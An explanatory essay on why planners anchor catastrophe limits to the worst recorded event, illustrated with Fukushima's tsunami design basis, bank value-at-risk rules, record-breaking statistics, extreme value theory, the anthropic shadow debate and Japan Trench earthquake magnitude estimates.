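# Estimating catastrophic risk from the historical record: tsunami defences, bank risk models and AI

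## How a historical record becomes a limit on expected losses

People preparing for rare disasters usually start from the disasters they know about. An engineer designing a sea wall looks up the highest waves on record, and a bank setting money aside against trading losses looks at how far prices have fallen before. This is sensible, and regulators often require it, but it goes wrong when people plan for nothing worse than the worst event on record.

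The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident is one of two standard examples of failure. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the power station. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had most recently estimated that the highest wave there would be about 6 m. The actual wave was about 13 m high, and its water reached 15.5 m above the local reference level, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The flood disabled pumps, batteries and generators, and three reactors melted down.

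The other example comes from the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Large banks had measured their trading risk with models fitted to recent data, from a period when markets were unusually calm. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the rules on bank capital, later acknowledged that when prices fell, most banks' trading books lost significantly more than the minimum capital those rules had required.

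### From the record to the limit

Planners followed the same steps for sea walls and trading desks. They chose a period of the past, took its worst event or fitted a curve to the record, added a margin, and wrote the result into a rule or a licence, which left anything larger outside the plan.

The *observation window* is the stretch of the past used to make the estimate. It may cover every year since people on a coast began to write about tsunamis, or a bank's last 250 trading days. When supervisors first let banks use their own models to set capital, they asked for a window of at least one year. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) warns that a short window could produce "a very low measure of risk" if it fell in a long stable period. The Committee still chose a one-year minimum because an estimate from a long window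 reacts slowly when markets change.

The contents of the historical record differ by field. A tsunami catalogue lists each event's date, its cause if known, and the heights the water reached at named places. Surveyors measure the heights of recent tsunamis from watermarks and lines of debris. For older events, researchers depend on chronicles and on sand that the waves left inland, so the catalogue includes fewer events from earlier periods. US rules for storing spent nuclear fuel, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design basis external natural events*, require applicants to collect records of how often and how severely external natural events have occurred, and to check those records for completeness.

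A price series is dense by comparison, with a price for every asset on every trading day, but an analyst has to work out from it what today's portfolio would have lost on each of those days. A *loss history* records the number and size of losses from a given kind of event, such as an insurer's file of every warehouse fire it has paid for since 1990. A risk register lists the risks an organisation faces, with a likelihood and a severity for each. It can look much like a loss history, but its entries are judgements, and one such as "Loss of the main data centre: unlikely, severe" may not be based on any past event.

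The simplest way to set a limit is to use the worst event in the window, as TEPCO did in the 1960s when it took the wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake as the highest to expect at Fukushima. The alternative is to fit a probability curve to all the events in the window and read off the size of a rare one. Engineers usually express rarity as a *return period*, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 1,000-year flood has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each year, or roughly a 4% chance of happening at least once in the 40 years that a plant might run.

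*Theory of Financial Risk* uses the same statistics for falls in asset prices and the levels of flooding rivers, and notes that a series of N independent observations is unlikely to include an event with a probability much smaller than 1/N. The worst flood in a 50-year record is therefore usually something like a 50-year flood. Its size depends at least as much on the length of the record as on any upper limit to how high the river can rise.

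A curve fitted to the historical record can extend beyond it, but the estimate then depends on the curve's *tail*, which covers rare and extreme events such as the worst trading day in a thousand. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two partners called the loss a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the chance of such an event at around 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> under the normal distribution, or bell curve, and 1 in 203 under a heavy-tailed curve of the same scale, which gives very large events more probability. Both curves can look reasonable in the middle, where nearly all the data lie. The choice of curve also affects how much it matters if an event is missing from the record. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) explains that with thin tails,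 harm builds up from many events that each matter little, while with heavy tails the largest event can outweigh all the others together.

Banks use the curve to find *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. In an example from GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, a bank with a ten-day, 99% VaR of $100 expects to lose more than $100 in only one ten-day period out of 100. VaR does not measure how much more it might lose in that period.

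The next step is to add a margin for the limits of the record. In 1971, Criterion 2 of the US Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* required reactor designs to take account of the worst natural events recorded at the site and in the surrounding area. It also called for "sufficient margin" to allow for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the data, but did not specify how large that margin should be. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations still had the same wording in August 2026.

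Bank supervisors required each bank to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average over the past sixty business days, whichever was higher. Many banks protested that a multiplier of three was too high. The Basel Committee replied that real price movements often have fatter tails than the models assume, and that the past is not always a good approximation of the future.

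So the people who wrote these rules did not believe that the record already held the worst case, but they calculated their margin from the record too. Tripling a VaR estimated from a quiet year still gives a modest sum, which may be too small if later years are worse. *Anchoring to the record* here means using the worst recorded event to set the worst event in the plan, with or without a fixed margin on top.

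Once a regulator accepts the number, it becomes binding. In a nuclear plant it is part of the *design basis*, the most severe event that the plant must withstand under its licence or the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* defines the corresponding accident as one that a facility must survive without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012) gives the example of a building code under which a building should be able to survive a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. A design basis need not be a recorded event, and for natural hazards the British regulator sets it at a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, according to the engineering consultancy FNC (2020). Few places have close to 10,000 years of observations, so analysts still have to extrapolate from a short record to reach that figure.

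In nuclear regulation, accidents past the limit are called "beyond design-basis" and get less attention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes them as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they "were judged to be too unlikely". Analysts study these sequences to learn what a design can take, but the design does not have to withstand them. An event is called *credible* if somebody has judged it likely enough to plan for, rather than merely possible. A severe storm at a coastal plant is plainly credible, but designers do not treat a meteorite strike on a reactor building as credible, even though one could happen.

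Banks can estimate losses past the line with a *stress test*, which calculates losses under a chosen severe scenario, whatever its probability. A mortgage lender might calculate its losses if house prices fell by a third. In practice, the scenario often comes from the same historical record. Under the rules in force before the crisis, British banks had to simulate a 1-in-25-year shock. In his speech *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, calculated the size of such a shock to economic growth. Over the 25 years before 2007, the worst growth figure was −1.4%. Over the much longer record available to him, the average 1-in-25-year figure was −3.8%.

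### Anchoring, forgetting and the Lucretius problem

Psychologists use "anchoring" in a different sense, to mean that a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, even when it carries no information. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

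A flood record does carry information. Even an unbiased engineer following Criterion 2 would start from the worst reported event, because the criterion requires it. The psychological effect may well influence how much margin people decide is enough, but training engineers to resist it would not change the rule.

Haldane blames a different bias, which he calls disaster myopia. The longer ago a disaster happened, the less likely people think it is, until they treat its probability as zero. A full record would correct this kind of forgetting, but people who have forgotten nothing can still anchor to the record. The banks' models combined both errors, because analysts fitted them to the years since the last crisis and so left earlier crises out of the data.

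The best-known name for this error, the *Lucretius problem*, comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events. In a passage from his book *Antifragile*, which Parrish reprints in *How Not To Assess Risk*, Taleb writes that risk managers take the worst recession or war on record as an exact estimate of the worst to come, and never notice that this event, when it happened, exceeded the worst one known at the time. He named the problem after the Roman poet who, according to Taleb, wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is the tallest one he has seen.

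The lines come from a passage on the eruptions of Etna in the sixth book of Lucretius's *De Rerum Natura*. Lucretius writes that a river seems huge to someone who has never seen a larger one, as does a tree or a man, and that whatever is the biggest of its kind a person has seen, "he imagines to be 'huge'" (William Ellery Leonard's translation, 1916). He is describing how size impresses people. The fool and his mountain are not in the poem, and Taleb himself added the conclusion that nothing bigger exists. The surrounding argument does support Taleb, though. Lucretius tells the reader to remember how boundless the universe is, and holds that it has enough in store for sudden earthquakes, typhoons and eruptions.

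Taleb's account of practice needs a similar correction. He writes that Fukushima's builders prepared for the worst past earthquake without imagining much worse. That is roughly right for the 1960s, but in 2008 TEPCO made trial calculations in which the water reached as high as 15.7 m at the site. The phrase "exact estimate" also does not fit Criterion 2 or the Basel multiplier.

A looser definition of the term holds up better against these objections. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which applies the term to artificial intelligence, defines it in one place as the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and in another as the stronger belief that nothing worse than the past could possibly occur. Few regulators seem ever to have held the stronger belief, but the weaker tendency is easy to find in their rules.

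### Three faults

An event can overshoot the limit for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The record may be too short to include the larger events that the same process can produce. The National Research Council notes that by 2001 there was geological evidence that very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If so, a century of measurements has about a nine-in-ten chance of containing none. The remedy is a longer record, drawn from chronicles or sediments if instrument measurements do not go back far enough.

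The record may also come from different conditions. Haldane compared the "Golden Decade" from October 1998 to June 2007 with much longer series. Over the long run, the standard deviation of British economic growth was four times as large as in that decade, and that of inflation was seven times as large. The modellers had vast numbers of high-frequency observations, but nearly all came from the same calm period. The calm also changed behaviour. *The Turner Review*, the British financial regulator's 2009 inquiry into the crisis, describes how the price of protection against volatility fell because volatility seemed to have declined, which raised apparent profits and bonuses and convinced traders that their strategies were sound. Tsunami risk differs in this respect, because a quiet century does not make the next earthquake larger.

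It is often hard to tell from the data alone which of these two faults is present. Haldane calls the Golden Decade a small-sample problem, which a longer window would fix. If markets really had changed, however, older data might also mislead, and the Basel Committee's worry about slow-moving estimates would be partly justified.

The remaining fault, which has little to do with statistics, is that somebody considered a larger event and set it aside. Flood planners in New Orleans left some historic hurricanes out of their calculations as outliers, according to Legal Planet. TEPCO had its 2008 figures and asked for further study. A longer record or a better curve may change nothing in such cases, because the planners already have the number and the dispute is over whether the event is credible. Setting an event aside is not always a mistake. FNC reports that Britain's regulator stopped at 1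 in 10,000 per year because attempts to describe rarer natural hazards gave results that could distort the picture of risk and lead to an unbalanced plant design.

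## What a short record can and cannot rule out

For a given return period, one line of arithmetic gives the chance that a short record has missed an event. An event with a return period of T years has a 1 − 1/T chance of not happening in any one year. If the years are independent of one another, the chance that the event is missing from n years of records is:

(1 − 1/T)<sup>n</sup>

The chance that a 100-year record contains no 1,000-year event is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 90%. For a 400-year record, it is still 67%. The same formula gives a roughly 4% chance of such an event in a plant's 40-year life (1 − 0.999<sup>40</sup>). Even a record as long as the return period has a 37% chance of not containing the event, so a town's century of flood data may well not include a 100-year flood.

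Instruments have never recorded an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary at the Cascadia margin, off the Pacific coast of North America. *The link between great earthquakes and the subduction of oceanic fracture zones* (Müller and Landgrebe, 2012) cites evidence of 13 such earthquakes there in the past 7,500 years, about one every 600 years, including a magnitude 9 in January 1700. At that rate, a century of instrument readings had an 85% chance of containing none.

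The same arithmetic applies to the claim that large wars have become less likely since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Wars with at least five million casualties began 93 years apart on average. If the risk had never changed, there would still be a 52% chance of going sixty years without one. Cirillo and Taleb oppose the idea of a "long peace", but they accept that the data cannot show whether the risk has fallen.

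### After a century with no events

Usually nobody knows the return period, and the planner has only the quiet record. One approach is to ask how high the yearly chance p could be before so many quiet years became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

After 100 years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of one is 2.95%. For a large number of years n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Drug regulators call this shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n trial patients has a particular side effect, 3/n is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk. At 99% confidence, the bound after 100 years without a catastrophe rises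 to 4.5%.

A hundred years without a flood over the sea wall does not rule out, at the 95% level, a flood that comes about once every 34 years. Lowering the upper bound on the annual probability to the 1 in 10,000 that British nuclear regulators use would take about 30,000 years without such a flood.

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. The same drug-safety article warns that when companies use it to assign frequencies to side effects, some unobserved ones can look more common than they are. The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them, and a historian could ask the same about a chronicle from a thinly populated coast.

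Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to get a single estimate. After s events in n years, the estimated chance of an event next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a century with no events, that is 1/102, or just under 1%, about a third of the upper bound.

Laplace derived the rule from a *prior*, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, in which every yearly chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. With no data at all, the rule gives a 50% chance of the event next year. That is an odd starting estimate for a tsunami, though it may suit a coin of unknown bias. Suppose instead that an engineer's geological evidence points to 1 in 1,000 per year and carries as much weight as 1,000 years of observation. After the same quiet century, the engineer's estimate is 1/1,100, or 0.09%. Over the next 40 years, the chance of at least one event is 28% on Laplace's prior and 3.5% on the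 engineer's. A century of data is too little to make the two estimates agree, though they would be almost equal after 100,000 quiet years.

### How often records fall

Those formulas use counts of events above a chosen size. Another formula gives the chance that a future event will be worse than any so far, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

Take a town with 60 years of river levels, one annual maximum for each year, that wants a wall to last 40 years. Imagine all 100 annual maxima, past and future, written on cards. The years are *exchangeable* if every order of the cards is equally likely. The highest card is then as likely to be in any one position as in any other, so it has a 40 in 100 chance of being among the last 40. In general, the chance that the next m years beat an n-year record is:

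m/(n + m)

A wall built exactly to the 60-year record therefore has a 40% chance of being too low at some point in its life. With 400 years of data the chance falls to 9%, and getting it down to 1% would take 3,960 years of data.

The case m = 1 is a classroom result. Ned Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), notes that the nth observation has a 1/n chance of being a new high, so the expected number of record highs in n years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or 4.76 for 65 years. Glick checked this against monthly rain and snowfall in Vancouver and found an average of 4.77, counting both highs and lows and reading each series forwards and backwards. People usually guess more, and their guesses are much further off for long series, where even a million observations should produce only about 14 record highs.

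New records become rare quite quickly, and an old one is easy to mistake for a limit. The highest value in n years has an even chance of being exceeded in the next n years. Yet the average wait for the next record is infinite (Wergen, 2012, *Records in stochastic processes*), because a few records stand for an enormously long time.

The 40% figure is an average over all the flood histories the town might have had. If its worst flood was twice as high as the second worst, the chance of a higher one is probably below 40%. The formula also doesn't predict how far the next record flood will exceed the last, which depends on how quickly floods become rarer as their height increases.

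### Extrapolating past the largest event

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values. *Extreme-value Statistics* (2024) traces it to a 1709 law dissertation in which Nicolaus Bernoulli applied probability to missing persons and life annuities. The theory's central theorem concerns the largest of many independent values drawn from one distribution. As the number of values grows, the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three shapes. The shape is Weibull if the values have a fixed ceiling. It is Gumbel if there is no ceiling but the tail thins out faster than a power law, as in a normal or exponential distribution. It is Fréchet if the tail follows a power law.

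Many analysts use a related theorem about every event above a high threshold, which wastes less data than keeping only the maximum. For a wide class of distributions, the chance that an event already past the threshold exceeds it by more than w is roughly:

(1 + ξw/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

In the generalised Pareto distribution, the scale σ sets the units and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with exponent 1/ξ. For the 331 wars in their data with more than 25,000 casualties, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a ξ of about 1.5 and a σ of about 90,600. With these estimates, a war above that threshold has a 15% chance of exceeding a million casualties, compared with about 1 in 47,000 for an exponential tail with the same σ.

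The exponent also determines how quickly event size grows with the return period. Under a power law with exponent α, the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>, so the size of the T-year event is proportional to T<sup>1/α</sup>. A tenfold longer return period multiplies the size by 10<sup>1/1.5</sup>, or 4.6, if the exponent is 1.5, and by 2.2 if it is 3. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the return period adds a fixed amount. The table uses a 100-year loss of 10 million in all three cases and a fixed addition of 4 million for the exponential tail.

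| Tail | 10-year loss | 100-year loss | 1,000-year loss | 10,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 2.2 million | 10 million | 46 million | 215 million |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 4.6 million | 10 million | 22 million | 46 million |
| Exponential | 6 million | 10 million | 14 million | 18 million |

A short record makes it hard to tell which row of the table applies, because only the largest events carry much information about the tail and a short record has few of them. The standard estimate of a power-law exponent from the k largest events has a standard error of about α/√k. With ten large events and an estimate of 2, the 95% range runs from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, which includes both exponents in the table. The 1,000-year loss could then be from about two to twenty times the 100-year loss, even if the tail is known to follow a power law.

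The record often leaves the probability of the most extreme events uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined deaths in major epidemics over 2,500 years and found an extremely heavy tail. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) refitted the data in two ways. A power law with an exponent of 0.344 fitted the epidemics above about 33,000 deaths, and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted the whole data set. The two curves are very close over the observed range and differ only at the extreme, where the power law gives higher probabilities. Yet only the power law has an infinite average. A common check for an infinite average is whether the largest event remains a sizeable share of the total as data accumulate. The comment shows that this share can shrink so slowly under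 the log-normal that the check is of little help here.

### Averages that come out too low

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average of past losses is usually below the true average, because much of the true average comes from events so rare that most samples contain too few of them or none. Averaging past losses instead of extrapolating therefore doesn't remove the need for a theory of the tail.

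For a power law with an exponent α above 1, the share of single losses below the true average is 1 − ((α − 1)/α)<sup>α</sup>. With an exponent of 1.5, this is 81%. At 1.15, the value behind the "80/20" rule, it is over 90%, a figure that also appears in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013). The average of a whole sample also tends to fall below the true average, though less often than a single loss does. The errors balance out over all possible samples only because a few samples include a giant loss and greatly overestimate the true average.

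War casualties are an extreme case. A generalised Pareto distribution has a finite average only if its shape parameter ξ is below 1, and Cirillo and Taleb found a ξ of about 1.5 for war casualties. But the average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the casualty scale so that the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015, mapped to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back. With past casualties scaled up to today's population, wars above their main threshold of 145,000 averaged 17.7 million casualties in the data and 36.9 million by the new method. At other thresholds, the new estimate was 1.85 to 2.88 times the average in the data. A later version of the work, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the true average at at least three times the sample average.

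The correction's reliability depends on the fitted curve. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19% of the people then alive, so the curve has to be extended from there to 100%. Individual death tolls are also poorly known. The usual figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of bad data by refitting the curve to 100,000 altered samples, each with up to a tenth of the larger wars removed at random, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them. Bad data therefore probably did not create the heavy tail, but the test cannot check the curve above 19%, where there are no wars to fit.

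### When years are not alike

All these results assume that conditions stay the same, and most also assume that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but a trend still violates it.

An upward trend makes new records more common. Glick cites a comparison from the 1950s in which records were much more frequent in British track and field championships than in annual rainfall at Oxford, because athletes were improving and the weather was not. Under a steady upward drift, the chance of a new record no longer falls towards zero, and Wergen gives an exact formula for it when values follow the Gumbel, a bell-like distribution. If the typical value rises each year by about 4% of the normal year-to-year spread, the chance of a record in the hundredth year is 4.9%, compared with 1% without drift. Over a century, the total rise is about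 four times the spread and would be obvious in a plot, but over ten years it is less than half the spread and easy to miss. Counting records can reveal a trend, since 100 years of random values with no trend have less than a 5% chance of producing ten or more record highs, but a drift can do harm long before it produces that many.

When observations depend on one another, a record contains less information than its length suggests. Suppose a bank's bad trading days came in blocks of ten. A window of 250 days would then hold only 25 independent observations. If all 25 were calm, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad days would be 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250 independent days.

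Earthquakes pose a different problem because strain builds up along a fault between large ruptures. Müller and Landgrebe describe cycles up to ten times as long as the roughly 100 years that earthquake catalogues cover. If the yearly chance of a rupture rises through the cycle, a quiet century may mean that the next rupture is closer, even though it lowers the upper limit on that chance calculated with the rule of three.

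### Records that only survivors can keep

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of the risk of events that could wipe out humanity are biased, because somebody has to survive a disaster to record it. Nobody could find evidence in the Earth's recent past of an asteroid impact that made human life impossible, however common such impacts are. Histories that contain such an impact lie in what they call the anthropic shadow. They suggest that this shadow may be visible in the impact crater record, which contains almost no craters that are both very large and recent.

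The main example Ćirković and colleagues use is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba's in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 some 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Humanity reaches the present if there is no eruption (a chance of 0.5) or if there is one and people survive it (0.05). Among the histories with survivors, only 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly cause extinction.

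In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 applies to survivors who already know the true chance and want to predict the frequency they will find, whereas a risk analyst has to estimate the chance from the frequency.

Suppose that people have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, and that they look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period rather than 1 in 2. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Overall, surviving with exactly one eruption on record is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. An observer whom eruptions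 could not harm would get the same ratio, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. In Thomas's terms, looking only at the comparison that assumes survival is base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

Thomas makes the same point with Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth, while Jack, who lives there, could not have. But they have the same facts about the eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

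Thomas considers the argument weakest where it depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence. On some views, a person who starts out not knowing who they are should, on finding out, give more weight to histories with fewer people. Because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, this means giving more weight to histories with more eruptions. Thomas replies that nobody should have to work out how a coin flip affects the future population before trusting that the coin is fair. That seems right for coins, though philosophers still disagree about the general principle. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, also defends the ordinary method of estimating risk, but allows for a high chance of having missed something.

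If Thomas is right, the rule of three works even for events that nobody could survive. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the anthropic shadow when estimating how often a cosmic event might destroy all nearby planets. Using Earth's fairly late formation as evidence, they concluded with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas instead treats the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as a record with no such event, which raises the bound to 4.5 billion years, about a third of the record's length.

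Ordinary survivorship bias is a separate problem, and Thomas does not deny it. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher would learn much more if the same people had been picked at random in their youth and had all reached 100. Loss records can have the same bias if an analyst collects them only from banks that are still open, because this leaves out the losses that closed the others.

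## The largest recorded earthquake and the largest possible one

Japan's 2005 seismic hazard map gave 7.7 to 8.0 as the largest magnitude to expect off Fukushima and Miyagi, according to the National Research Council. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a 9.0 earthquake has about 32 times the seismic moment of an 8.0 and about 90 times that of a 7.7.

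Seismic moment is the rigidity of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slips and the average distance it slips. In 2011, a section of the fault about 500 km long and about 200 km wide slipped 10 m on average. With a rigidity of 40 gigapascals, that gives 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> newton-metres (N·m), in the middle of the published estimates of 2.9 to 5.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. *Moment magnitude* is two-thirds of the base-10 logarithm of the seismic moment, minus 6, which comes to just over 9 for the 2011 earthquake.

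Setting a maximum magnitude therefore means judging how much of a fault can break at once and how far it can slip. Before 2011, seismologists based both judgments largely on recorded earthquakes.

### Segments, plate age and the old magnitude scales

Off north-eastern Japan, the Pacific plate slides beneath Honshu at about 8 cm a year, along a fault that reaches the sea floor at the Japan Trench. Government seismologists divided this fault into segments, guided by 11 earthquakes since 1611, and gave each segment its own expected magnitude and probability. With one exception, off Miyagi, they assumed that an earthquake would stay within one segment. In 2011 a single earthquake broke at least five segments.

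Some evidence supported dividing the fault into segments. Off Miyagi, earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 had struck roughly every 30 years, and some of them seemed to break the same patch of fault. But a patch that often breaks alone can also break as part of a larger rupture.

The choice of segments strongly affected the expected magnitude. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, compared the lengths of earthquakes' aftershock zones with their magnitudes and concluded that a rupture's length, width and slip all grow in proportion. This means a rupture twice as long has eight times the moment, which adds 0.6 to the magnitude. A rupture five times as long has 125 times the moment, which adds 1.4. That is roughly the difference between the bottom of the hazard map's range and the 2011 earthquake.

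There was also a theory for why this coast should have no giant earthquakes. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquake in each subduction zone with the age of the sinking plate and the speed at which the plates converged. Magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where a young plate was sinking quickly. This was physically plausible because young sea floor is warmer and more buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above. The plate off north-eastern Japan moves fast but is about 130 million years old, and the relation gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 there. However, a zone could appear in the comparison as one that didn't produce giant earthquakes because its last one came before the invention of the seismometer.

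The magnitudes in the record were also unreliable at the top end. An older scale uses the height of surface waves that usually take about 20 seconds to pass. It misses slower waves, so its readings start to level off at around magnitude 8. In 2011 the fault slid for 150 seconds and put much of its extra motion into these slower waves, and Kanamori found that the earthquake measured only 8.2 on this scale. Seismologists introduced moment magnitude, which does not level off, in the late 1970s, but the 2005 hazard map did not use it. The National Research Council suspects that the map's magnitudes were too low partly for this reason.

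A longer written record did not necessarily produce a better estimate. Among the earlier estimates that Kagan and Jackson collected, one based on earthquakes since 1611 gave a maximum magnitude of about 8.5, while one that went back to 599 gave a maximum between 7 and 8. Geologists had also found sand from a tsunami in 869 and modelled the earthquake that caused it, but they put its magnitude at only about 8.3 or 8.4. Officials were due to include a repeat of that earthquake in a revised forecast in April 2011.

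### After the Sumatra earthquake

In December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where an old plate sinks slowly. The 1980 relation between plate age, plate speed and maximum earthquake size had put the limit there at about magnitude 8. Stein and Okal rechecked the relation in *Spatial Distribution of the largest megathrust earthquakes*, using better measurements of plate speed and other new data, and found that much of the correlation vanished.

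They suggested that the apparent differences between trenches might come from short records. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the usual rule for how often earthquakes of different sizes occur, earthquakes above magnitude 8 are about three times as common as those above 8.5. A trench's short record could easily include a few earthquakes above 8 and none above 8.5, especially if the largest earthquakes are even rarer than the law predicts, as they are worldwide.

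Stein and Okal also showed that one stretch of fault can produce earthquakes of very different sizes. Along the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, the whole region sometimes slipped in one earthquake and sometimes in several over a few years. In Chile, large earthquakes had struck about every 130 years for four centuries. If the fault had slipped as far in each of them as it did in the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, it would have moved faster than the plates do. Either large earthquakes had been unusually frequent, or some of the earlier ones had been smaller. Later geological studies supported the second explanation, finding that the 1737 and 1837 earthquakes were smaller than the one in 1960, while the 1575 earthquake was comparable to it.

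In 2008 Robert McCaffrey calculated how large an earthquake each subduction zone could produce if its whole length broke. According to Kagan and Jackson, for Japan he used a fault 654 km long with an average slip of about 16 m, which gives a magnitude of 9.0. The plates take roughly 230 years to move that far. McCaffrey assumed that the largest earthquakes account for only 43% of the total seismic moment, so he put their return period at about 532 years.

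The possibility of a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan was therefore in the scientific literature three years before one happened. The National Research Council found no sign that Japan's disaster planners had considered McCaffrey's paper or one that Stein and Okal published in 2007. Many seismologists had not absorbed the new work either. In *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake* (2011), Lay and Kanamori, a co-author of the 1980 paper, called the event "a terrible surprise" for geophysicists around the world.

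### The moment budget

The formula for seismic moment also gives the moment a fault has to release each year if the slip in one earthquake is replaced by the distance the plates move in a year. For the Japan Trench, a fault 620 km long and 104 km wide, a rigidity of 40 gigapascals and a plate speed of 8.25 cm a year give 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> N·m a year. This assumes the fault is fully locked between earthquakes, so all the plate motion builds up as strain. If only half the motion builds up, the figure is 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> N·m a year.

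Kagan and Jackson also assume that half the motion builds up, but they use stiffer rock and get 1.76 × 10<sup>20</sup>. They cite an independent estimate of 1.63 × 10<sup>20</sup> by Ozawa and colleagues. The 2011 earthquake released about 230 years' worth of moment at Kagan and Jackson's rate, or more than 360 years' worth at the lower rate of 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The actual interval between such earthquakes should be longer, because smaller ones release some of the moment.

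From 1977 to 2010, recorded earthquakes in the area released only 0.32 × 10<sup>20</sup> N·m a year, or 18% of Kagan and Jackson's rate. Over those 34 years the shortfall was about 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> N·m, enough for one earthquake of magnitude 8.5. If no earthquake could exceed the hazard map's upper figure of 8.0, making up the shortfall would have taken an 8.0 about every seven years, but the largest earthquake in the period was a 7.7.

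The weak point in this argument is *coupling*, the share of plate motion that builds up as strain. Plates can also creep past each other or slip too slowly for anyone to feel. Studies from 1984 and 1993 compared the slip in about a century of recorded earthquakes with the plate motion, and estimated the coupling off north-eastern Japan at only 18% to 24%. GPS data from the late 1990s, which track how the land deforms as strain builds up, gave 54% to 65%.

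The lower estimates depend on the record being complete. If the largest earthquake is missing from the record, its slip is missing too, and the analyst will attribute that part of the plate motion to creep. Seismologists had already made this mistake on the Kuril trench, just to the north. Recorded earthquakes there accounted for about a third of the plate motion, and seismologists usually assumed the rest was creep until researchers found sand left by much larger tsunamis in the past.

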